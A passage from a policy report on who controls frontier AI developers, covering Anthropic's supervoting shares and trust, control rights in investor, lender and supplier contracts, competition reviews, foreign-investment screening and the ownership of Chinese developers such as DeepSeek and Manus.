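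Ten-vote shares at Meta and Alphabet generally turn into one-vote shares when their holder sells them, so founders gradually lose control as they sell stock. But Anthropic's founders can dispose of nearly all their stock and keep 50.1% of the vote until too few founders are left.

### Protection from investors

The main argument for special shares is that ordinary shareholders could replace a board that put safety ahead of profit. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from this kind of shareholder pressure. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors who bought at the listing could read the terms first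 and pay less if they disliked them.

Shares with extra votes do not seem to have hurt investors in the past. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Over their first three years, companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed comparable shares by 2.4 points. These figures don't measure safety, and they don't show that extra votes caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes.

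Special shares protect a company only from its shareholders. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, one executive explained that rivals were racing ahead, and special shares do not remove that pressure. The founders' votes protect any decision the founders make, whether to keep a safety commitment or abandon it. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* observes that the founders' votes and the trust both concentrate long-term control at the top.

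The trust is meant to address this objection, because its members do not work for Anthropic or profit from its shares. But they may lack expertise in AI safety. Anthropic's filing lists it first among the fields the trustees are meant to know, but the four in office are best known for their work in global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair, although trustees who choose directors may need sound judgement and a willingness to offend the chief executive more than technical knowledge.

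It is also unclear who could hold Anthropic's trustees to account, whereas OpenAI's foundation answers to two attorneys general. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less, can sue its directors for failing to balance its duties. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily buy. But people who might be harmed by an unsafe model cannot bring that claim unless they own enough stock, and the claim is against the directors, not the trustees who chose them.

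In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's structure. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt employees who hold stock. Those employees also hold the Class E votes that can help override the trust, so investors could influence the outcome of a dispute by selling.

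## Finding control in investment, loan and supply contracts

Amazon and Google have no general voting rights at Anthropic, but they supply its computing power, have promised it more money if certain conditions are met, and sell its models through their cloud marketplaces. Such marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Share registers don't list the contracts behind these arrangements, so an official has to read the contracts themselves to find out how much power such partners have.

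### Rights that work without votes

Most lenders and suppliers negotiate clauses to make sure they get paid, not to run the AI developer. Some of those clauses also give them some power over decisions about safety. For example, a lender that can refuse consent to the sale of major assets may be able to stop a developer from selling its model weights.

| Right | Clause to look for | Event that would show its use |
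|---|---|---|
| Veto over listed decisions | "Protective provisions" in a charter or investor agreement; "negative covenants" in a loan | A request for consent, followed by a changed or abandoned plan |
| Board observer | Right to attend meetings and receive papers, with any exceptions for conflicts of interest | Attendance lists; the observer's comments in the minutes |
| Information rights | Access to accounts, forecasts or unreleased models, and limits on using them | Reports that reach one partner before anyone else |
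| Convertible debt | Conversion price, class of share, ownership cap, repayment date | Conversion into shares; new terms agreed just before repayment is due |
| Funding released on milestones | Who judges whether the developer has met the milestone, and who can defer payment | A refused or late payment; a waiver with conditions |
| Exclusivity | Sole-supplier terms; a right to match rivals' offers | A rival's offer that the developer turns down or routes through the partner |
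| Power to stop supply | Termination, suspension and default clauses | A notice of termination or default, even if the supplier later withdraws it |

Microsoft has held several of these rights at OpenAI. It had a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board from November 2023 until July 2024. An observer cannot block a decision, but hears about it while the directors can still change their minds. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025, so OpenAI used Oracle's data centres in 2024 through Microsoft's platform. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to the 2025 restructuring.

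These rights can constrain a developer without leaving any record of a refusal, because a developer that expects to be refused may never ask. Officials should therefore ask executives which plans they dropped because they expected a partner to object, and check board papers for such plans.

### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom, which develops AI chips with Google, has the most unusual terms of any partner. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of that rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo explains that Anthropic can use the notes only to cover the rent, not to draw cash.

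The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt each quarter. After five years, a $1 billion note would have grown to one of these amounts:

- at 9%: 1 × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ = $1.56 billion
- at 13%: 1 × (1 + 0.13/4)²⁰ = $1.90 billion

The extra $340 million is a penalty that gives Broadcom little say over Anthropic, but the default terms could give it more. *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters article published by KSL, reports that certain payment or performance defaults could make much of the lease due at once while also limiting Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic could therefore lose the loan when it needed it to pay the lease. Broadcom could then enforce the contract or waive the breach, and could ask for something in return for a waiver.

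An official should start with the definition of "Breach Period" and the list of defaults, and check whether the list includes a cross-default, a clause under which a breach of one contract counts as a breach of another. The official should also watch for a waiver or an amendment soon after a missed payment. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its listing, so the absence of such events so far means little.

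The official also has to check who the creditor is. Broadcom can bring in a financing partner, and the notes can convert into Anthropic shares. Other companies own some of the chips Anthropic uses. In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion special-purpose vehicle that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group, describes another vehicle with $34.5 billion of debt, $30 billion of which has Broadcom's support. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, lenders who had never dealt with the company might decide what to do next.

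### Google's revenue targets

In March 2026 Google agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion in further financing, available on request until December 2030. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that access depends partly on Anthropic meeting targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months, and that Google can defer the money tied to those targets. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them.

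A revenue target can discourage caution even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a developer holds back a model for six months because of a dangerous test result. Its sales fall below the target, which gives its investor the right to delay a payment. The investor has no say over the release, but the contract has made holding back the model more expensive. Access to chips can depend on sales too. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* reports that Anthropic's access to extra capacity depends on its continued commercial performance.

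For now, Google's funding gives it little leverage over Anthropic. Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing, which reduced its remaining commitment to $10 billion. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying private share sale, according to Zinner, so it could manage without the last $10 billion. The same clause would matter much more at a developer that was running out of money.

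### Amazon's milestones and ownership cap

Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps, and each step becomes available when Anthropic reaches a computing capacity milestone under the companies' commercial agreements. The chip maker AMD made a similar promise of up to $5 billion, tied to the delivery and deployment of its own chips. Such terms reward a developer for relying more on the investor's hardware.

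The contracts also cap Amazon's ownership of Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap, which limits the protection for Anthropic. In October, Amazon still held $6.2 billion of interest-free loans that had not converted into shares because conversion would have taken it over the cap. After the November listing, Amazon owned 14.6%. It may have waived the cap, or the contract may count shares differently from the prospectus. An official would have to check the formula to find out which.

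Those loans also gave Amazon the right, at maturity, to recover its money by setting it off against payments it owed Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Officials should look for set-off clauses wherever a lender is also a customer or a sales channel, because they let the lender collect by paying the borrower less, while an ordinary lender has to wait for repayment or sue.

### What the public versions leave out

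Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, including the Broadcom, Google and Amazon agreements, but blacked out large parts of them. Securities rules let a company withhold terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material (important to investors). The withheld terms include chip prices, Google's revenue targets, the capacity units behind Amazon's milestones and several conversion prices.

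An outsider can still learn which rights exist, who holds them and roughly what triggers them, but not how close a trigger is. If, hypothetically, Google's target were $40 billion and Anthropic's revenue $41 billion, a short delay to a model could make Anthropic miss the target and lose the funding. If the target were instead $10 billion, the clause would hardly matter. The public contract is consistent with either target.

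Filings by the other parties to a developer's contracts can fill some of the gaps in its own disclosures. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 ties between the companies, such as share stakes and supply contracts.

| Where the filings name the tie | Number |
|---|---|
| Both sides | 4 |
| Anthropic's prospectus only | 8 |
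| The partner's filings only | 4 |
| Neither | 2 |

The prospectus omits some ties, including Anthropic's commitment of about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company. The omission may be proper, because each company decides what matters to its own investors. The deal is worth about 39% of Akamai's revenue a year but is small beside Anthropic's other commitments. Cape Fear Advisors also point out that the prospectus identifies principal shareholders and related parties by their voting shares. Amazon and Google therefore do not appear in the sections where a reader would first look for influential owners.

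A regulator should ask for the unredacted contracts. It should also ask for a list of all agreements with each large partner, since a developer files only the ones it considers material. Even complete contracts would not show whether anyone had used them to apply pressure. Zinner found no sign in the public record that Anthropic's suppliers had done so.

### The American study of AI partnerships

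Competition authorities have studied these ties because a company can weaken a rival without buying it. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports its staff's findings.

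The cloud companies had rights of consultation, control and exclusivity "to varying degrees", including in some cases possible influence through board seats. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services, which the staff called circular spending. The three cloud companies, which were all building competing models, could also see sensitive information, such as how the developers' models performed and how much computing a developer would need.

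The staff warned that contracts and technical barriers could make it harder for developers to change suppliers. They did not decide whether any investor controlled a developer or had broken the law. To protect trade secrets, they combined or anonymised much of the evidence, so readers often cannot tell which company held which right. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dissented in part, and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement.

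The report is a good guide to the kinds of clause that exist, but its figures for the size of the deals are out of date. It put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion, and the total had reached $18 billion by June 2026.

### Britain's test of material influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether these investors had gained influence. British merger law recognises three levels of control: a majority of votes, control in practice without a majority, and "material influence" over a company's policy. A deal that gives a buyer any of these can count as a merger.

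The CMA normally presumes material influence above 25% of the votes, because a holder of that size can block the most important shareholder resolutions. It may examine stakes of 15% or more, and smaller ones in exceptional cases. It also considers board seats and contracts. Its guidance gives the example of a lender that could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company follows a particular policy, or whose veto rights go beyond what it needs to protect its investment. Because the test covers these other sources of influence, it suits AI partnerships better than one based on shareholdings alone.

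The CMA reached a different kind of answer in each of its three main cases:

- **Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024.** The deal was too small. Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies did not meet the alternative test based on their share of supply. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
- **Google and Anthropic, November 2024.** The CMA concluded that Google had not gained material influence. Google had no votes or board seat, and the CMA did not think its financing, supply and distribution agreements made Anthropic dependent enough on it.
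- **Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025.** The CMA found that Microsoft had had material influence since 2019. But a new review required a move to a higher level of control, and the CMA did not find one. OpenAI had also become less reliant on Microsoft for computing power by then.

Only Microsoft clearly had material influence, but its partnership avoided a full investigation because it had held that influence for years. That makes sense in merger law, which reviews changes in control. A safety regulator, however, needs to know who has influence now, regardless of when they gained it.

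The two Anthropic decisions are also out of date. The turnover threshold is now £100 million, but Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so it would exceed the threshold if 1% of its sales came from Britain. The CMA would then have to consider influence over Anthropic, and the contracts are far larger than those it reviewed in 2024. Broadcom's default terms resemble the CMA's example of a powerful lender more closely than Google's revenue targets do.

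### Whether dependence amounts to control

A developer cannot train a model without chips, whatever its charter says about who makes decisions, so on one reading a supplier that can halt training has control. The best evidence for this view is Anthropic's contract with SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. It covers up to $120.5 billion of computing into 2029, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. After initial fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

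*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum commitments at $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. Spread evenly over the contracts, these minimums together come to just under $3 billion a month. Anthropic's monthly bill for SpaceX's capacity could therefore exceed the three minimums combined, although Anthropic may spend more than the minimum with each company. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, and he could end the arrangement without breaking the contract.

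On the opposite reading, Anthropic's competing suppliers and large cash reserve keep it free of supplier control. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and describes them in its prospectus as one "fungible pool" (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If one supplier made demands, Anthropic could move work to the others. The suppliers would also lose if the relationship ended. Cape Fear Advisors estimate that Anthropic's yearly commitment to SpaceX equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue. Its commitment to Amazon equals only 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, but Amazon valued its Anthropic investments at $238.7 billion in September and would hurt itself by withholding chips.

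A rough calculation can help to choose between these readings. If a supplier provides a share *s* of a developer's computing, gives *n* months' notice, and would take *r* months to replace, the loss is

*s* × (*r* − *n*) months of the developer's total computing,

or zero if the replacement arrives in time. Suppose a supplier provides 40%, gives three months' notice and takes nine months to replace. The developer loses 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 months of computing. That would be a painful delay in a race with competitors, but not a halt. A sole supplier with the same terms would cost it six full months and could probably dictate policy.

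By this measure, no single supplier currently seems able to control Anthropic. SpaceX has real influence because it could seriously delay Anthropic, but doing so would cost SpaceX a large part of its own income.

Having several suppliers helps less when they share an interest, and all of Anthropic's suppliers gain when it trains and sells more models. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments as they deliver capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. The $117 billion it kept from the share sales would cover bills at that rate for about 20 months without any revenue, excluding salaries and other costs. Anthropic could therefore afford to pause sales briefly for safety reasons, but a long pause would bring it into conflict with most of its creditors, even if none had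 ever tried to influence its policy.

### A scoring table for contracts

A regulator could score each partner's rights from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means no power over the developer's decisions, and 1 means access to information or a right to be consulted. A partner scores 2 if it can delay a decision or make it much more expensive, and 3 if it can block or force one alone. Separate scores for normal times and for the period after a default would show the power that lenders can use only after a default.

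The provisional scores below for Broadcom's relationship with Anthropic are based on the public record. Scores given as ranges depend on points that the full contracts could settle.

| Right | Evidence | Normal times | After a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | About $1 billion of non-voting shares, less than 0.1% of the company | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoes | Depends on the conditions in the notes and lease | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
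| Board or information rights | No reported observer, but Broadcom has to know Anthropic's chip needs well in advance | 1 | 1 |
| Conversion into shares | All $42 billion of notes would become less than 3% of the company at the listing price | 0 | 0 |
| Withholding money | Certain defaults limit Anthropic's use of the notes | 0 | 2 |
| Exclusivity | Anthropic also uses chips from other suppliers | 0 | 0 |
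| Stopping supply | A default could make much of the rent due at once | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 |

The regulator should act on the highest score rather than the total, because one decisive right is enough for control, even though several minor ones do not add up to it. The score for vetoes is the most uncertain in normal times, so the regulator should first ask for the conditions in the notes and lease. It should then ask what share of Anthropic's training will run on the leased chips after deliveries begin in 2027, because that share could raise the last score from 2 to 3.

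Two officials might reasonably disagree about whether a right deserves a 1 or a 2. They could reduce such disagreements by scoring one named decision at a time, such as pausing a training run for six months. Broadcom could not prevent that pause as long as Anthropic kept paying the rent and met its other obligations. If the pause led to a missed payment, Broadcom might be able to demand that training resume in return for a waiver. A regulator that gave Broadcom a high score for the period after a default could require Anthropic to report any default, waiver or contract change within days.

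## Identifying foreign and state influence

A foreign government can hold any of the shares or contracts described so far, openly or through someone who follows its instructions. Ownership thresholds are a poor guide to its influence because it may split its stake among several funds, or learn more from one board seat than from 5% of the votes. Officials who review foreign investment for national security have dealt with this problem for decades, and they define control more broadly than most beneficial-ownership rules do.

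### How American reviewers define control

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide "important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone uses it. That power can come from votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together.

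The rule lists ten such matters, including transferring the main assets, closing or moving research facilities, ending significant contracts, setting policy on secret technical information, and dismissing senior managers or staff with access to sensitive technology. A foreign investor that could decide any of these at an AI developer might control it with very few shares, as the rule's examples show.

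| What the foreign investor holds | Does it have control? |
|---|---|
| 7% of the votes, and the right to end significant contracts | Yes |
| 9%, with vetoes that cover the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13%, one of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20%, with an irrevocable promise to stay passive | No |
| 10% each for five investors who financed the purchase jointly and vote as a block | Yes, as a group |
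| 49% of a fund that its general partner runs alone | No |
| 49% of a fund, with a veto over major investments and a say in who sits on company boards | Yes, over the fund |

The rule also does not count some common investor protections as control, including a veto over the sale of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. Lawyers could dispute whether this exception covers a veto over selling an AI developer's weights. The weights account for much of the company's value, but the company would still have its staff, data and contracts after selling a copy.

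If several foreign investors hold stakes in a company, CFIUS considers whether they belong to the same state. GIC and Temasek, Singapore's two state investors, have both invested in Anthropic, so CFIUS could consider their stakes together even if each makes its own decisions.

### Smaller stakes that bring access

A 2018 law extended CFIUS's powers to some investments that give the buyer no control. The company must be a "TID business", meaning one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The regulation, as reproduced by the legal website FindLaw, covers an investor that gets any one of these rights:

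- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate a director;
- involvement in the company's substantive decisions other than by voting shares.

The 13% investor in the table does not control the company, but its board seat would still make the deal reviewable if the company were a TID business. A frontier developer probably is one because its chatbot stores health details about more than a million people. Export rules determine whether its model weights also count as critical technology.

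Financial accounts and sales figures do not count as technical information. An investor that owns 1% of a developer could therefore come under review because it sees test results for an unreleased model, while a purely passive investor that owns 9% and receives only quarterly accounts would not.

CFIUS treats foreign money more leniently when it comes through an American venture fund. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* lets a foreign investor sit on a fund's advisory committee without triggering a CFIUS review if several conditions are met. The fund's manager must not be foreign, and the investor must neither control the fund's decisions nor see the developer's technical secrets. This seems reasonable for a pension fund, but it means that a foreign state can supply much of a fund's money without CFIUS examining the investment.

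### The steps of a review

1. The parties file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice.
2. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days.
3. If concerns remain, CFIUS investigates for up to 45 more days, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary cases.
4. CFIUS clears the deal, agrees conditions with the parties or refers it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it.

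Filing with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is usually voluntary. Cautious buyers file anyway, because CFIUS can examine a deal it never cleared, even years later, and the president can order the buyer to sell.

eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing when an investor with substantial foreign-government ownership acquires a substantial interest in a TID business. For the government's stake in the investor, "substantial" means at least 49%. For the investor's stake in the business, it means at least 25% of the votes, according to eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*. All of Anthropic's Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a state fund would have to own just over half of them to reach 25%. At the listing price, that could cost about $500 billion. A separate rule requires filings for some investments in export-controlled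 technology, whatever the size of the stake.

CFIUS keeps its filings confidential, so outsiders generally cannot tell whether it has reviewed a particular state fund's investment in an AI developer, or what conditions it imposed.

### Defence contractors

CFIUS usually examines an investment once, but the Pentagon monitors companies for as long as they are cleared to handle classified information. Its Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency checks them for "foreign ownership, control or influence". The agency asks whether a foreign interest has the power to direct a company's management or operations in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work.

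A contractor starts by completing a ten-question form, Standard Form 328. It asks about:

- foreign holders of 5% or more of any class of shares;
- foreign citizens on the board or in senior management, and directors who also work for foreign organisations;
- foreigners' power over appointments;
- contracts with foreigners and debts to them;
- any foreign customer that provides 5% or more of revenue, and whether foreigners together provide 30%;
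- voting shares held in nominee names, if they amount to 10% of a class.

The last question covers anything else that might give foreigners influence. Larkfield AI, the invented developer whose foreign licensee owns no shares, would have to disclose the licence as a contract and perhaps again as a source of revenue. New York could copy most of these questions for its own form. A large developer with customers worldwide would answer yes to many of them, so officials could use the answers only to decide what to investigate.

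If the agency finds a problem, it can require a remedy that matches the foreign holder's power.

| Remedy | When the agency uses it | What happens to the foreign holder |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The holder cannot choose a director | The board formally excludes it from classified information |
| Special security agreement | The holder owns or controls the company | It keeps a minority of board seats, and government-approved outside directors outnumber its representatives |
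| Proxy agreement | The holder owns or controls the company, and the government wants more separation | Approved American citizens vote its shares; it keeps the profits |
| Voting trust | As for a proxy agreement | It also transfers legal title to the shares to approved trustees |

Under a special security agreement, the company may need a further government decision before it can see the most sensitive secrets. A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust doesn't need that decision because its owner gives up nearly all its power, though the owner usually still has to approve a merger or a sale of the business.

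A proxy agreement would suit a safety regulator that was willing to allow foreign investment in a developer but not foreign influence over it. Anthropic did something similar by giving Amazon and Google non-voting shares. The Pentagon can insist on a proxy agreement because the contractor would otherwise lose its clearance, but it has no such leverage over a developer that does no classified work.

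### Britain and the European Union

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer needs approval before it acquires more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors. A deal completed without approval is void. One of the sectors is AI used for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. A general-purpose AI developer in Britain would almost certainly work in at least one of these areas. Ministers can also call in smaller purchases for review if they give the buyer material influence over a company's policy. The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones.

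The most useful part of the Act for AI covers assets, including software and technical knowledge. Ministers can review a deal that gives someone the right to use such an asset, even if no shares change hands. The first deal they blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence that would have let a Chinese company use vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester. The same power could cover a licence to run a copy of a model's weights, if the weights had a sufficient link to the UK.

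The EU's revised regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 (Wolters Kluwer, *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*), but its main rules apply only from 17 January 2028 (Baker McKenzie, *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation*, 2026). Until then the 2019 regulation stays in place, and it does not oblige countries to screen investments. Barth, Kemp and Coleman (2026) report that several countries have already begun to adapt their laws.

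From 2028, every EU member state will have to screen foreign investment in a common list of sensitive areas. Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026) reports that the list includes AI and that the rules cover foreigners who invest through an EU subsidiary. Each country still makes its own decisions, so a foreign fund could buy a stake in a French developer if France approved, even if every other member state objected.

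| System | Who decides | Stakes below 25% | Review after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CFIUS; the president for a ban | Covered if they bring control, or certain rights in a TID business | No time limit if CFIUS has not cleared the deal |
| United Kingdom | A government minister | Covered if they bring material influence | Up to five years, but within six months of learning of the deal |
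| EU from 2028 | Each member state | Depends partly on national law | At least 15 months and up to five years |

The EU periods in the table come from Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026) and apply to deals that nobody notified to the authorities. The Commission must also set up a secure system and database for national authorities by July 2027, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line*. That could help an official in Dublin learn what an official in Berlin already knew about a fund. But the countries will share only some of their cases, because a filter limits notifications to high-risk cases, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026).

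### Gulf and Singaporean state funds

GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, has the clearest published stake of any state investor in Anthropic. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) puts the stake at about 1%, bought for more than $4.5 billion. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 (GIC, 2026), and GIC was one of six co-leaders of the next round in May (Anthropic, 2026).

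MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has invested in three competing developers. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment there, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI. Its founding partners are the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. A beneficial-ownership test could easily miss this link to the state because he can chair MGX without owning any of it.

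MGX has not published its percentage of Anthropic, but its reported profit sets a lower limit. A spokesperson put its unrealised gain at about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17. The stake must be worth at least as much as the gain, so MGX holds at least

$20 billion / $97.17 = 206 million shares,

or about 1.1% of Anthropic's roughly 18 billion. If these are all voting Class A shares, they carry a little under 1% of the general vote. The true holding is larger because MGX also paid something for its shares.

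| Fund or company | Developer | What is known | What has not been published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIC, Singapore | Anthropic | About 1%; more than $4.5 billion invested | Exact votes; any side letters |
| Temasek, Singapore | Anthropic | A significant investor in the May 2026 round | Amount and votes |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | At least 1.1%, from its reported gain | Exact stake, votes and any side letters |
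| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI and xAI | The rounds it joined | Its share of each round |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Took part in three rounds | Amount and votes |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | xAI | $3 billion, announced in February 2026 | Any rights beyond the shares |

The Qatari entry comes from Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, invested in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so $3 billion of xAI shares went from 1.2% of xAI to about 0.24% of the combined company.

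Some of the gaps may soon close. Large investment managers generally have to file a list with the SEC of the US-listed shares they held at the end of each quarter, and the first lists to include Anthropic are due in mid-February 2027. The lists will not show private agreements between a fund and the company, or cover shares in OpenAI while it remains unlisted.

### Who owns China's developers

DeepSeek had the simplest ownership structure of the leading Chinese developers when it became famous. Company records from 2024 showed that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84% of the company through other entities. High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, provided the money. He would have counted as the controlling owner under any of the usual tests, though a sale of new shares since then would have reduced his percentage.

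Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is harder to trace. The technology group Alibaba told its investors in 2024 that it had bought about 36% for roughly $800 million. Moonshot has raised money repeatedly since, which will have diluted that stake unless Alibaba bought more. Alibaba's own shares are spread among stock-market investors, but a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership has the right to nominate most of its directors, which a shareholder list would not show.

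Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Before the listing, its founders and their associates held roughly a third of the votes and had agreed to vote together. Investors backed by local governments had also put in money. In March 2025 alone, Zhipu announced more than 1 billion yuan from investors in Hangzhou, 500 million from a state company in Zhuhai and 300 million from a fund in Chengdu.

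It is hard to decide whether to add together the stakes held by different Chinese city funds. CFIUS can consider a country's national and local governments together, and Beijing could presumably tell all these cities how to vote. But Chinese cities ordinarily compete to attract companies, and a city fund's managers may care more about getting a local office than about national AI policy. An official should list the stakes separately, then add them up to show the worst case.

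The Chinese state can also take a very small stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary, which holds licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese services, and appointed one of its three directors. A search of the shareholders of ByteDance's parent company, which is in the Cayman Islands, would not reveal this stake. ByteDance has said the stake does not affect its business outside China. The United States also took a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company.

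Many Chinese technology groups list abroad through contracts, in what lawyers call a variable interest entity. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of some internet businesses, so the structure works as follows:

1. Foreign investors buy shares in a company in the Cayman Islands, which owns a subsidiary in China.
2. A separate Chinese company holds the restricted licences. Its legal owners are Chinese citizens, often founders or managers.
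3. Under a set of contracts, those citizens let the subsidiary vote their shares and buy them on demand, and the licensed company pays its profits to the subsidiary as fees.

Alibaba runs part of its business through a licensed company. The Chinese company register lists Chinese citizens as its owners, but they have signed contracts giving up the votes and profits. Foreign investors' control depends on whether Chinese courts would enforce those contracts against the citizens. If the government decided that the arrangement was illegal, the investors could lose the business while still owning all their shares.

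### China's review and the Meta–Manus case

China has reviewed foreign purchases under its current security rules since January 2021. The National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning agency, runs the reviews with the commerce ministry. The rules cover important information technology and count an investor as having control if it holds at least half of a company or can significantly influence its decisions. An initial check takes up to 15 working days, a general review up to 30, and a special review 60 or more.

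The sale of Manus tested how far that power extends. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, began in China with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that Manus raised $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark in May 2025, then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. Meta bought Manus on 29 December for more than $2 billion.

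In the spring of 2026, Chinese officials blocked Meta's purchase of Manus on national-security grounds and ordered Meta to undo it, even though on paper an American company had bought a Singaporean one. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that in August Manus told some users it would delete the data they had generated since the purchase. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) described the reversal as a rare unwinding of a high-profile international technology deal.

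Manus's founders took back control, but outsiders still did not know who would own the company. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions about the Chinese group Tencent becoming its largest shareholder. Manus had been through an American-led funding round, a foreign takeover and a forced separation in about 16 months. A regulator that asked for an ownership statement every two years could have missed all three changes.

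The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Chinese authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the review. China did not need to own any of the company to do this. An official who looked only at where Manus was registered would have thought Chinese control unlikely.

The order also could not erase what Meta's engineers had learned, even if the companies deleted data and returned shares. Meta had owned Manus for more than five months by the time the two separated their systems.

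### What stops checks across borders

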